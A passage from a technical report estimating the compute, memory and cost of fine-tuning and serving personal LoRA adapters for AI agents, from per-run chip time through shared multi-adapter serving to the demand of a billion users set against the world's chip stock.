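The first row uses prices for Qwen3 8B at Tinker and Llama 3.1 8B at Together AI, and the other two use prices for Kimi K2.6. Tinker charges about five times the estimated cost of the chips in the first case, 14 times in the second and 19 times in the third. Part of the difference covers profit, staff and hardware that stands idle between jobs. Part of it is surely that chips run well below 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second when training large models. We can't tell from the prices how much each cause contributes, but we can use them to set a rough ceiling on chip time. Unless Tinker sells at a loss or gets chips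 far more cheaply than Together AI's customers do, the $4.84 it charges in the second case can't pay for much more than 73 minutes of H100 time, compared with the estimate of five and a third minutes.

Tinker's prices also support using active parameters to estimate computation. Training costs $4.84 per million tokens on Kimi K2.6 and $4.10 on Qwen3.8-27B, which uses all of its 27 billion weights for every token. The prices are close even though Kimi has 37 times as many weights in total. Training GPT-OSS-120B, which has 117 billion weights but only five billion active, costs $0.74.

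The reinforcement learning estimate is the least reliable of the three. The formula implies that generating a token should cost half as much as training on it, but on Kimi K2.6 generation costs $5.49 per million tokens and training costs $4.84. Generation is more than twice as expensive per FLOP as training because a model writes one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch weights from memory for each one, which leaves its arithmetic units idle much of the time.

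The formula leaves out the additional charge for reprocessing an agent's history. If each rollout has 20 rounds, reprocessing the whole history at every round adds about 95,000 tokens per rollout. Even at Tinker's discounted rate for text it has already processed, this would add about $1,300. Long histories also make training more expensive. Tinker's standard version of Kimi K2.6 handles 32,000 tokens at once. Training the version that handles 128,000 costs $15.40 per million tokens, more than three times as much as training the standard version.

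A real run can take far more chip time than these estimates imply. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run that trained a rank-32 adapter for Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in 12 hours on 64 Nvidia GB300 chips. The run had 60 training steps with 64 rollouts each, and no rollout could exceed 4,096 tokens, so it processed at most 15.7 million tokens. If K3 has 104 billion active parameters, the number Thinking Machines lists for K3's successor, K3.1 Pro, the formula gives about 10¹⁹ FLOP, or seven H100-hours. The run used 768 chip-hours on GB300s, which are faster than H100s.

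One rollout per chip is far too little work to keep a machine like that busy, and generation and training had to alternate on the same chips. LMSYS was demonstrating new software on the day of the model's release, so a commercial service should do much better. Still, the formula was off by a factor of more than 100, so estimates that use it for reinforcement learning need to account for how many rollouts run at once.

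Dollar figures go out of date faster than FLOP counts. H100 rental prices rose by 35% between January and the autumn of 2026, according to data in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. An estimate should therefore give FLOP and chip-hours first, and include a date with any price.

### When an adapter matches full fine-tuning

All three cases assume that an adapter works well enough. Schulman and colleagues ran the most systematic test, varying the rank from 1 to 512 and searching for the best learning rate (the size of each training step) in every setting. On small and medium-sized datasets of instructions and worked reasoning, LoRA learned as much from each example as full fine-tuning and performed equally well at the end.

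They found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning under two conditions. First, the adapter has to cover all the layers, especially the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights. Adapters on only the attention layers did worse than adapters on only the feed-forward layers, even with the same number of weights. Second, the training data has to fit within the adapter's capacity. After a certain amount of training, which depends on the rank, an adapter falls behind full fine-tuning. Very large batches of examples per training step also hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank didn't help.

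Thinking Machines offers a way to estimate whether the data fits in an adapter. Text contains at most about one bit of information per token, and a network can store about two bits per weight. By this estimate, a million tokens of email would fit easily in an adapter with 43.6 million weights. But the two-bit figure is a maximum, reached after very long training on artificial data. At the rate Mind Lab found in its memorization tests, this adapter could recall only about 44,000 tokens exactly.

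Other evidence mostly agrees. The model-hosting company Baseten (2025) tuned a model to write clinical notes and found that rank 8 and above matched full fine-tuning even with 30,000 examples of about 6,000 tokens each, while ranks 1 and 4 began to fall short. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) collects less favourable results. In a 2024 comparison by Biderman and colleagues on Llama 2, ranks 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning, and rank 256 caught up on following instructions but not on continued pre-training. In an experiment that repeated each run 10 to 20 times, LoRA trailed by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples. A gap of that size would hardly matter for an email assistant, but it might for a system that sorts dangerous requests from harmless ones.

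Reinforcement learning should need less adapter capacity, because each rollout provides only a score. Thinking Machines counts that score as about one bit, regardless of the rollout's length. The 32,000 rollouts in the third case would therefore supply about 32,000 bits, while even a rank-1 adapter for an eight-billion-parameter model has about three million weights. In the company's experiments on mathematics problems, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning.

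However, an adapter with enough capacity to learn a task may still not learn it reliably. Mind Lab ran reinforcement learning 216 times on Qwen3 8B, using six random starting points for each combination of nine ranks and four batch sizes. Ranks 16 and 32 did best, with average gains of 8.5 to 12 percentage points depending on the batch size. The best runs at rank 1 did about as well, but the average at that rank ranged from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.5. Mind Lab largely fixed this by choosing different starting values for A and B. Rank 256 adapters gained only about five points, less than those at ranks 16 and 32, and needed more storage.

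Kazakov and Javat saw a much sharper failure on the same model. Accuracy on hard mathematics problems stayed between 76% and 79% up to rank 32, fell to 73.1% at rank 64, and collapsed to 4.7% at rank 128. Larger batches made the collapse start at a lower rank. Schulman and colleagues had not seen such a collapse at high ranks. Kazakov and Javat attributed the difference to a combination of batch size, the number of training steps and the way the learning rate changed during the run. Two other kinds of adapter, which restrict the update in different ways, stayed stable over a wider range of settings. No adapter helped when the base model was too weak. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best result with any adapter was 3.9%.

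Adapters also work on the largest models, but the evidence is weaker than the side-by-side comparisons on small models. *On the Scaling of PEFT* reports that reward rose smoothly when Mind Lab trained an adapter for Kimi K2, and that the model kept its general abilities. KrASIA says the results were reportedly close to those of full-parameter training. In the run on Kimi K3, the model went from solving 13 of 30 competition problems to solving 23.

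Mixture-of-experts models can also fail because the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them do their arithmetic slightly differently. As Jiang explains, if the router scores two experts at 0.501 and 0.499 in one program and at 0.498 and 0.502 in the other, the token goes to different experts, and training then adjusts weights that had no part in the answer. To prevent this, Mind Lab records the router's choices during generation and repeats them in training. Without this step, accuracy got worse over the course of a run.

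On this evidence, a rank of 16 or 32 on all layers is a sensible default, and the factor of 4 is a reasonable basis for estimating the computation needed to tune a personal agent.

### Common errors in estimates

Some mistakes change the result so much that they are easy to spot by redoing the worked cases.

| Error | Effect |
|---|---|
| Using total instead of active parameters | The second case rises from 320 seconds to nearly 3 hours |
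| Using the H100's peak speed | The third case falls from 43 hours to 17, or to 9 with the 8-bit peak |
| Treating the 2,000 tasks as 2,000 training examples | The third case falls to under 2 hours |
| Counting the training on rollouts but not their generation | The third case falls to 28 hours |

The 8-bit peak is especially likely to mislead because Epoch AI bases its H100-equivalents on it. Dividing a tuning run's FLOP by that speed makes the run look about five times as fast as it would be.

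Failed runs are harder to allow for. Training at rank 128 took Kazakov and Javat about as much computation as training at rank 1 and produced a useless model. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) notes that LoRA is more sensitive to its settings than full fine-tuning, above all to the learning rate, so a new model or task often needs more than one attempt. The search for good settings can take far more computation than the final run. Mind Lab's 216 runs used roughly 50 to 300 million tokens each, which by the formula comes to a total of 360 to 2,200 H100-hours. A provider that tunes the same base model for many owners can do that search once and reuse the settings. A firm that tunes only one agent can't spread the search over many agents, and it should state how many runs its estimate includes.

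The calculation should also include evaluation. Kazakov and Javat tested their models on 60 competition problems with 32 attempts at each, because a single attempt is weak evidence of the ability of a model that answers differently every time. With rollouts of 10,000 tokens on the model in the third case, one test would take 51 minutes of H100 time. Repeating it ten times during training would add a fifth to the 43 hours. In the second case, where training takes 320 seconds, one such test would take almost ten times as long as the training.

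## Running many tuned agents on shared hardware

Owners pay for tuning once or occasionally, but a tuned agent needs a chip every time it runs. The amount of memory and chip time it needs depends on whether it can share them with other people's agents, which depends mostly on how the provider tuned it.

### Why separate copies are wasteful

With full fine-tuning, each owner's copy of an eight-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes of a chip's memory, even when the owner isn't using it. An 80-gigabyte H100 can hold four copies with some working space left over. If each of the four owners uses their agent for half an hour a day, the chip is idle for at least 22 hours.

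A provider could load each copy only when its owner needs it, but then the owner has to wait. *HydraServe*, by Lou, Qi and colleagues, describes these slow starts as a common problem in public clouds and attributes them to the size of the models and the complexity of the software around them. *MinT* (2026), Mind Lab's account of its own system, reports that merging an adapter into a model with 30 billion weights and loading the resulting 61-gigabyte copy took 402 seconds, while loading the adapter alone took 46.

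Separate copies also waste computing power. A chip writing text spends most of its time fetching weights, and it can apply each fetched weight to many requests, a technique called batching. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2023) found in *Punica* that with short texts, writing the next token took 11 milliseconds for one request and 13 for 32 requests together, a 27-fold increase in output. With longer texts the increase was 16-fold. But all 32 requests have to use the same weights, and one person's copy rarely has more than one request to process at a time.

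### How one base model serves many owners

With adapters, a provider can batch requests from different owners, because most of the weights are the same for all of them. A shared server works like this:

1. The server loads the base model into the chip's memory and keeps it there.
2. A request arrives with the name of its adapter. If the adapter isn't in the chip's memory, the server copies it from the machine's ordinary memory, or from disk or network storage.
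3. The request joins the batch. At each weight matrix W, the chip does the base model's multiplication for all the requests in one operation.
4. For each request, the chip also works out the adapter's correction and adds it. If x is the list of numbers that represents the current token, the result is Wx + (α/r)B(Ax).
5. After each token, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones take their places.
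6. When the chip's memory fills up, the server removes adapters that nobody is using. Their files stay in ordinary memory or on disk.

The brackets in step 4 mean that the chip multiplies the list by A first, which shrinks it to a few numbers (16 for a rank-16 adapter), and then by B, which expands it again. The two multiplications take very little arithmetic. If the chip multiplied B by A first, it would create a full-size matrix for every owner, which sharing is supposed to avoid.

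The chip must also hold a context cache (or KV cache) for each active request. The cache stores intermediate results for all the tokens so far, which saves the model from reprocessing the whole text each time it writes a new token. Context caches and adapters compete for the memory the base model leaves free.

### The first systems

Punica ran versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion to 70 billion weights on A100s. It produced 12 times as much output as existing software on the same hardware, and added two milliseconds per token. Copying an adapter from ordinary memory took about two milliseconds, and each round of the batch took about 30, so a new request could join the next round without delaying the others. Punica sends each new request to the busiest chip that still has room, which leaves other chips empty so the operator can stop renting them.

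*S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested how many adapters a single chip could serve. The system keeps all the adapters in ordinary memory and fetches those for the next batch while the chip works on the current one. Adapters and context caches share one pool of chip memory, divided into small pages, so that either can use any free space. On an 80-gigabyte A100 with a seven-billion-weight Llama model, S-LoRA handled 8.05 requests a second with five adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, a loss of 5%. Speed barely changed between 1,000 and 2,000 adapters because the number used in each batch stayed about the same. A system that kept a separate merged copy of the model for each adapter handled 2.04 requests a second with five adapters and ran out of memory at 100, the next number tested.

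The figure of 2,000 adapters is less impressive than it sounds, because the adapters were small and seldom used. At 7.61 requests a second in total, each adapter got one request about every four minutes on average, and the prompts and answers averaged only 260 tokens each. The adapters had rank 8. If they covered only the attention layers, which Sheng and colleagues describe as typical, each took up about 17 megabytes, compared with 87 megabytes for a rank-16 adapter on all the layers of Qwen3 8B.

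The traffic in this test was artificial. The team also used a real log from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models, but the log contained no adapters, so the team treated the roughly 26 models in it as adapters.

### Tests with more adapters and real traffic

The best evidence on real use comes from *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun and colleagues, 2025). The team, mostly at Microsoft, analysed a week of traffic from October 2025 at an unnamed company with more than 1,000 adapters. For one base model in one region, five adapters received over 70% of the requests, and each of the others received well under 1%.

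A company can merge each of its few busy adapters into a separate copy of the base model and run that copy on dedicated chips. The hosting company Fireworks AI recommends this to any customer with only one tuned model, because a shared deployment has a lower maximum throughput under heavy load. The other adapters have to share chips, since none of them would keep a chip busy. The adapters in this traffic belonged to products with millions of users. A personal adapter has one user, so nearly all personal adapters would be little used and have to share chips too.

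Jaiswal and colleagues also found that large adapters slow down small ones. When a rank-8 adapter shared a chip with a rank-128 adapter, the 95th-percentile wait for the first token rose by 84%, because the software sizes its work for the largest adapter in the batch. The team grouped adapters of similar rank and moved them as demand changed, which let them meet the same response-time targets with up to 50% fewer chips.

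MinT has the largest collection of adapters. Mind Lab built a million of them for Qwen3-30B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, and stored them in about 106 terabytes. A million copies of the model, each with an adapter merged in, would take 61,000 terabytes. Mind Lab then ran selections from the collection on one server with four chips.

| Where the adapter is | Number in the tests | Delay |
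|---|---|---|
| In the chips' memory, in the current batch | 64 | Answers start after about half a second under light load |
| In the server's ordinary memory | 369 to 550 | 95% of requests finish within 6 seconds with 128 adapters in rotation, and within 37 seconds with 512 |
| In shared storage | 1,000,000 | About 1.4 seconds to load each adapter, one after another |

Customers could therefore call up any of the million adapters, but only 64 could run together. With 64 adapters already loaded, every answer began within five seconds at up to two requests a second, but at four requests a second, only 72% did.

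Loading was slow because each adapter file, though only 110 megabytes, consisted of 37,248 separate pieces. When requests for 16 unloaded adapters arrived together, the last adapter took 23 seconds to load. Repacking the files into 672 pieces cut the loading step to 0.16 seconds. Loading new adapters also raised the 95th-percentile wait to 24 seconds for people whose adapters were already running. Mind Lab reduced this to under ten seconds by loading new adapters gradually in the background before letting anyone use them. Loading 32 adapters this way took almost seven minutes.

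These tests used artificial traffic and rank-1 adapters, which had learned unreliably in Mind Lab's own reinforcement learning experiments. A rank-16 adapter for the same model takes up 1.7 gigabytes, so a million of them would need 1,700 terabytes.

Some providers offer serverless computing, where customers pay for each request instead of reserving a chip. *Predictive-LoRA* (2025) describes a serverless system that forecasts which adapters customers will need and loads them in advance. Its forecasts were right 86% of the time. With 1,000 adapters, it handled 145 requests a second, compared with 95 for S-LoRA. On a seven-billion-weight model, it cut the median loading delay from 68 milliseconds to 22. The test used a request pattern from Azure Functions, Microsoft's service for running small programs, so it doesn't show how well anyone can forecast demand for personal agents.

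### A worked example

Suppose a provider has 10,000 customers, each with a 50-megabyte adapter for the same eight-billion-weight model, and 2% of them are active at once.

| Item | Calculation | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| All adapters | 10,000 × 50 MB | 500 GB |
| Active adapters | 200 × 50 MB | 10 GB |
| One base model | (8 × 10⁹) × 2 bytes | 16 GB |
| A separate model for every customer | 10,000 × 16 GB | 160,000 GB |

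The base model and the active adapters take up 26 gigabytes, which fits on one H100. The separate models would fill 2,000 H100s. The provider can keep the idle adapters in ordinary memory, though they may need more than the estimated 500 gigabytes. MinT used 587 megabytes of ordinary memory for each 110-megabyte file, and at that ratio the 10,000 adapters would need 2.7 terabytes. The provider could keep the least-used adapters on disk.

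The H100 has 54 gigabytes left for context caches, or 270 megabytes per active customer. *InfiniLoRA* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) puts the cache for 1,024 tokens at 0.16 gigabytes on Llama 3 8B. Each customer therefore has room for about 1,700 tokens, or 1,300 words, which is plenty for drafting an email.

It is far too little for an agent that works through a long task. A history of 32,000 tokens needs a cache of about five gigabytes, a hundred times the size of the adapter. An H100 then has room for 12 agents, so the 200 active customers need 17 chips. If the provider used separate models and loaded only the active ones, three would fit on each chip and the provider would need 67 chips. Sharing still saves three-quarters of the hardware, but the number of agents that fit on a chip depends mostly on the length of their histories and hardly at all on the size of the adapters.

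Sometimes the limit is the number of different adapters in a batch. Mind Lab estimated that serving 2,300 different adapters at once, at 64 per server, would take 36 servers (144 chips), although 15 servers could handle the number of requests.

### What breaks sharing

The worked example assumes that all customers use the same base model. If they were spread evenly over ten base models, the provider would have to keep all ten loaded, and the average batch would be a tenth of the size. Full fine-tuning is the extreme case, because no two customers share any weights.

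Large adapters also make sharing harder, and mixture-of-experts models tend to have very large ones because each expert needs its own A and B. InfiniLoRA calculates that 100 gigabytes can hold 474 rank-64 adapters for Llama 3 8B but only 16 for Qwen3-30B, which has 128 experts in each layer. Each Qwen3-30B adapter takes up 6.2 gigabytes, about a tenth of the size of the model.

When too few adapters fit in memory, requests wait even though the chip has computing power to spare. *InfiniLoRA* reports this problem with 256 adapters on Mixtral, another mixture-of-experts model. The 95th-percentile wait reached hundreds of seconds when only a small share of the adapters fit. *PLoRA* (2026) reports that context caches and adapter operations take up 97.8% of the memory in shared serving but only 3% of the computation, so a provider that buys more chips for their memory pays mostly for idle processors.

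PLoRA proposes moving the adapters to a shared pool of memory with some processing power of its own. InfiniLoRA proposes putting them on a separate group of chips that serves several copies of the base model. With the same total number of chips, InfiniLoRA handled three times as many requests as S-LoRA within the same time limits, though the test simulated how popular each adapter was.

Mixture-of-experts models also needed new software, because each token in a batch may need a different combination of expert and adapter. *Efficiently serve dozens of fine-tuned models with vLLM on Amazon SageMaker AI* (Robinson, Saupe and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon added support for this to vLLM, a free program for running models. The first version took ten times as long as the untuned model to start an answer, because it recompiled part of the code for every new text length. In a test with eight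 adapters, later versions cut that delay by 87% and generated text more than five times as fast.

Agents that read the same text can normally share its context cache, but *ForkKV* (2026) points out that they can't when they have different adapters. Each adapter changes the intermediate results, so the server has to keep a separate cache for every agent. If 12 colleagues' agents read the same 32,000-token contract, the server needs about 60 gigabytes of cache, whereas 12 agents on an unmodified model could share a single cache of about five gigabytes. ForkKV recovers part of the saving by splitting each cache into a part that all the agents share and a part that depends on the adapter. Agents customized by written instructions largely avoid this extra memory use.

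Rules about customers' data can prevent sharing even when the technology allows it. In shared serving, one running program usually handles requests from many customers. Sui, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *ServerlessLoRA* that this violates the isolation between customers that serverless computing requires. A bank that insists on its own machine can still share it among its staff, but must pay for any time it sits idle. The company that Jaiswal and colleagues studied must keep models tuned on customers' data within set regions, so it can't send work for those models from a busy region to a quiet one.

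### Who gains from sharing

Large operators can share hardware more cheaply than small ones, partly because their demand is steadier. Suppose each customer is active 2% of the time, independently of the others. An operator with 100 customers has two active on average, but needs room for six, three times the average, to cover nearly all peaks (up to three standard deviations above the average). An operator with 10,000 customers has 200 active on average and needs room for about 242, only 21% more. Real customers tend to be active at the same time, since most of them work during the day, so both operators need more spare capacity than this.

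A large operator also spreads the cost of holding the base model over more customers. This matters more for Kimi K2, which alone fills the memory of 25 H100s, than for an eight-billion-weight model, which leaves most of one H100's memory free. Sharing a base model also helps with training. Mind Lab trained three adapters on one loaded base model in 1,736 seconds by overlapping the runs, compared with 3,081 seconds when it ran them one after another.

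Sharing hardware can be cheap enough that customers pay nothing extra each time they use a personal adapter. Fireworks AI advertises hundreds of adapters for Llama 3.1 8B at the base model's price of $0.20 per million tokens. A vendor's price is weak evidence of its costs, but the measurements from Punica and S-LoRA make the offer plausible.

These economies of scale level off, however. InfiniLoRA reports that a chip needs tens to hundreds of simultaneous requests to make full use of its memory bandwidth while generating text. If 2% of customers are active at once, 5,000 customers supply 100 requests. An operator with many more customers has to add servers, each with its own copy of the base model, at roughly the same cost per person. For small base models, a hyperscaler therefore has a large advantage over an operator with a few dozen customers, but not much over one with several thousand.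 The hyperscaler may also have better software. Amazon reserves some of its settings for its own cloud services, where its test model generated text 19% faster than with the free version of vLLM.

More importantly for control, customers get the low price only if they use a base model that the operator already keeps loaded for others, and the operator chooses those models. A customer who wants an unusual model has to pay for a dedicated chip or find another operator with enough customers for it. Someone with an adapter for a popular open-weight model can more easily move it to another operator.

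Small operators can also share hardware among their own users. Sheng and colleagues ran 200 adapters for a seven-billion-weight model on an A10G, a modest data-centre chip with 24 gigabytes of memory. Their standard test sent it two requests a second, which would be 36 requests an hour for each person in a firm of 200. The software is free. Hugging Face's *TGI Multi-LoRA* describes a similar setup, with 30 tuned models served from a single deployment. Li and colleagues mention EdgeLoRA, which serves adapters on devices with even tighter limits.

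A firm like this could run a personal agent for every employee without a tuning service or a cloud provider, as long as a small base model was good enough and the agents' histories stayed short. To run a model the size of Kimi K2, it would probably have to rent a share of somebody else's hardware.

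## Adding up the demand of a whole population

A billion personal adapters would be one for about every eight people alive. The number of chips needed depends on the chip time for one training run, multiplied by the number of users and by how often the provider retunes each agent. The population totals below are this report's own calculations from the per-agent estimates, not published figures. Epoch AI provides the figure for the world's stock of chips and an estimate for running agents, which can serve as a test.

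### Chips for a billion tuning runs

H100s needed = users × retunes per month × chip-seconds per retune ÷ 2,592,000

Training an adapter on a million tokens takes 80 chip-seconds for a model with eight billion weights, so a billion of these runs take 80 billion chip-seconds. Dividing that by the 2.6 million seconds in 30 days gives about 31,000 H100s working day and night.

| What each of a billion users gets | H100s running continuously | Share of the stock at the end of 2025 |
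|---|---|---|
| Monthly retune, 8 billion weights | 31,000 | 0.2% |
| Monthly retune, 32 billion active parameters | 123,000 | 0.8% |
| Daily retune, 8 billion weights | 930,000 | 6% |
| Daily retune, 32 billion active parameters | 3.7 million | 23% |
| Monthly reinforcement learning, 32 billion active parameters | 59 million | 370% |

The first row represents a small amount of hardware. Colossus 1, a single data centre in Memphis, had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, according to Epoch AI.

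The daily rows assume a million tokens every day, which is about 10,000 short emails and far more than most people write. Computation depends on the total number of tokens trained on per month, counting repeats, so a provider that trained each day on only that day's new text would use no more in a month than if it trained on all the text at the end. The daily figures apply to a provider that trains on old material again at every retune, or one that trains on long records of the agent's own work.

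A large company could rent the 59,000 H100s needed to run reinforcement learning separately for each of a million users, but a billion users would require 3.7 times the world's stock. Monthly runs for a billion people would cost about $40 trillion a year at the $3,306 per run that Thinking Machines' Tinker service would charge. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts all capital spending on AI in 2026 at close to $1 trillion, or almost 1% of the world's output. Unlike separate runs for each user, a single shared adapter takes 43 H100-hours however many people use it.

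### The world's stock of chips

Epoch AI estimates that chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but buyers need time to install them. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were operating at the end of the year, and all 20 million would have been operating by the end of March 2026. The shares above use the 16 million figure. If installation takes two quarters, only 12 million were operating at the end of 2025.

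These numbers are rough because most of Epoch AI's ranges for chip sales span a factor of about two, and its estimates do not subtract retired chips. The H100-equivalent also overstates the speed available for tuning. It represents 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), while the tuning estimates assume only about a fifth of that speed.

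The stock of chips tripled in 2025 and grew 2.6 times between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. If it keeps growing at between those rates, the 16 million chips at the end of 2025 will become 42 to 48 million by the end of 2026 and well over 100 million by the end of 2027. The 59 million chips needed for universal reinforcement learning would at that point be about half of the stock or less, though nobody would have that many to spare.

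Growth at that pace is far from certain. The computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, reports that the world has about 20 million AI chips and is on pace for 200 million by the end of 2028, because the number doubles every nine months. But Epoch AI's nine-month doubling is for the computing power added each quarter, which grows partly because newer chips are faster, so the number of chips should grow more slowly. The two measures are easy to mix up because both happened to be about 20 million in late 2025.

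### Comparing tuning with running

Running a model takes 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and training an adapter takes 4. If the agent runs on the model it was tuned from, the parameters cancel out:

running ÷ tuning = (2 × tokens processed) ÷ (4 × tokens trained on)

An agent that processes a million tokens a day processes 30 million a month. If its provider retunes it once a month on a million tokens, running it takes 60 ÷ 4 = 15 times as much computation as tuning it. A billion such agents would need about 460,000 H100s (3% of the stock) with the small model and 1.85 million (12%) with the larger one.

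The ratio of tuning computation to running computation depends on how the provider tunes. With daily retuning on a million tokens, tuning takes twice as much computation as running. One reinforcement learning run takes the same amount of computation as 32 months of running.

Caching reduces the computing needed to run agents. An agent sends back its history at every round, and the server can reuse its earlier results for most of it. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, describes this reuse as extremely high in agents' work. If 80% of the million daily tokens came from the cache and needed no computing, the ratio of running to tuning would fall from 15 to 3. At 99%, it would fall to 0.15, and tuning would need more computing than running.

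Cached text still uses computing resources, because the model has to attend to it and the system has to move the cache between chips, ordinary memory and disks. A ratio of 0.15 is therefore too low for agents with long histories.

Slow text generation has the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculates timings for Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, using requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. Reading the input takes about one millisecond of computation per request. To write the answer, the rack must fetch 500 gigabytes of weights 1,000 times, which takes 868 milliseconds whether it is serving one request or hundreds. Arithmetic becomes the limit only with around 870 simultaneous requests, at 1.5 milliseconds per request.

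Prices give an idea of the size of this effect. At Tinker's rates for Kimi K2.6, an agent that wrote all 30 million of its monthly tokens would cost $165 a month to run, or 34 times the price of the retune. Most agents read far more than they write, so their ratio is lower, and heavy caching could bring it well below 15.

### Testing the totals

Epoch AI's calculation provides a direct check on the estimate that running a billion agents on the larger model would take 1.85 million H100s. It covers all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power, or roughly eight million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI adjusted its theoretical speeds to match 111 real test runs, then estimated how much text these chips could produce with Kimi K2.6.

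A billion agents, each processing a million tokens a day, together process 11.6 billion tokens a second. How much of that is output depends on the length of the requests, so the last two columns divide the total accordingly.

| Tokens read and written per request | Output these chips could produce per second | Share of these chips needed | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion tokens | 6% | 0.5 million |
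| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion tokens | 7% | 0.6 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million tokens | 18% | 1.4 million |

The simple formula therefore gives a result 1.3 to 3.6 times too high by this test, which is close for an estimate of this kind. The main reason for the gap is probably that Epoch AI assumes newer chips that do most of the arithmetic with 4-bit numbers, which is much faster. Neither calculation includes the savings from caching between rounds.

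The type of chip matters more for running agents than for tuning them. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that one GB300 equals eight H200s on Epoch AI's index of capacity for agents, a much bigger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit speed. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, had about 73% of the world's capacity for running agents but only 50% of its peak computing power. However, in a check of the index with Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted speed.

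At a million tokens a day each, a billion agents would use 1,000 trillion tokens a day, which is also a plausible amount of text. A spokesperson for China's statistics bureau said in July that the country was already using several hundred trillion a day, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about five billion tokens a second worldwide in the spring, a bit under half of the billion agents' total, and finds that demand is growing about tenfold a year.

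A million tokens a day is low for agents that do paid work. According to reports cited by Epoch AI, Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 24 million per person per day. By the formula, a billion agents at that rate would need about 44 million H100s, nearly three times the stock at the end of 2025. Caching would greatly reduce this number, but heavy use by everyone could still exceed the supply even without any fine-tuning.

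A rougher check is to compare this demand with OpenAI's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI had around a billion users and used about half of its 2025 computing power to serve them. If that split still held in December, serving took about 870,000 H100-equivalents. Retuning a model for each of a billion people every month would add 4% to that figure with the small model and 14% with the larger one. OpenAI's users mostly had a chatbot rather than an agent, so the comparison shows only that a company already serving a billion people would have enough computing power to tune a small model for each of them.

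### Storage

A billion adapters of 50 megabytes each take up 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes). A billion full copies of a model with eight billion weights take up 16 exabytes, or 320 times as much.

All the GB200 and GB300 systems sold by the end of 2025 had about 800 petabytes of chip memory, based on Epoch AI's figures for racks sold and memory per rack. The adapters would fit into 6% of that, although a provider would keep most of them on disk, where space is much cheaper. The full copies would need 20 times that 800 petabytes.

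Adapters for mixture-of-experts models can be far larger. A rank-16 adapter for Qwen3-30B takes up 1.7 gigabytes, so a billion of them would take up 1.7 exabytes. A provider with that many users has a strong reason to choose a low rank, or to leave the experts out of the adapter and accept any resulting loss of quality.

The context caches that serve as active agents' working memory can take up more space than small adapters for every user. If 2% of a billion users are active at once and each agent has a history of 32,000 tokens, the caches take up about 84 petabytes on Llama 3 8B, at 131 kilobytes per token. That is 1.7 times as much as a billion 50-megabyte adapters. Kimi K2.6 is a much larger model, but it compresses its cache, so the same 20 million histories would take up about 22 petabytes, based on Epoch AI's figure of 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens.

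### When the base model changes

A provider that switches to a new base model has to retrain every adapter. If the latest million tokens from each user are enough, the switch takes one extra run per person. For a billion people, that comes to 22 million H100-hours with the small model and 89 million with the larger one.

The number of chips needed depends on the deadline. Spreading the extra runs over a month doubles that month's tuning. To finish in a week, the provider needs 130,000 H100s for the small model or 530,000 for the larger one. Until the runs finish, the provider must also keep both base models loaded, each serving only some of the customers.

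A million tokens may not be enough, because the old adapter had also learned from earlier months. If the provider retrains on a year of text, or 12 million tokens per person, the larger model requires 1.5 million H100s for a month, or 6.3 million (40% of the stock) for a week. One such switch a year doubles the average demand for tuning, and four raise it fivefold. With four switches, most of the tuning restores what customers already had.

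The provider also needs to have kept the training text. At about four characters per token, 12 million tokens take up 48 megabytes, roughly the size of the adapter itself. If customers require the provider to delete their data after training, the provider has to ask for the data again or start over.

Hypernetworks could make switching take much less computing power. At the speed of Sakana AI's hypernetwork, generating a billion adapters would take less than 280,000 chip-hours, though that speed comes from tests with single documents on a small model.

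### Which assumption moves the answer most

Each row in this table changes one assumption in the same base case, in which the larger model is retuned monthly for a billion users on a million tokens each. That case requires 123,000 H100s, or 0.8% of the stock.

| Assumption | Change | H100s needed | Share of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Reinforcement learning on 320 million tokens | 59 million | 370% |
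| Frequency | Daily, with a million tokens each time | 3.7 million | 23% |
| What the total includes | Running at a million tokens a day, without caching | 2 million | 12% |
| Chip time per run | The most that Tinker's price could pay for, 73 minutes | 1.7 million | 11% |
| Data | 10 million tokens per retune | 1.2 million | 8% |
| Share of chips at work | 20% at any moment | 620,000 | 4% |
| Base model | Replaced yearly, with retraining on 12 months of text | 250,000 | 1.5% |
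| Size of the stock | 12 million instead of 16 million | 123,000 | 1% |
| Size of the model | 8 billion weights | 31,000 | 0.2% |
| Who needs a personal adapter | One user in ten | 12,000 | 0.08% |

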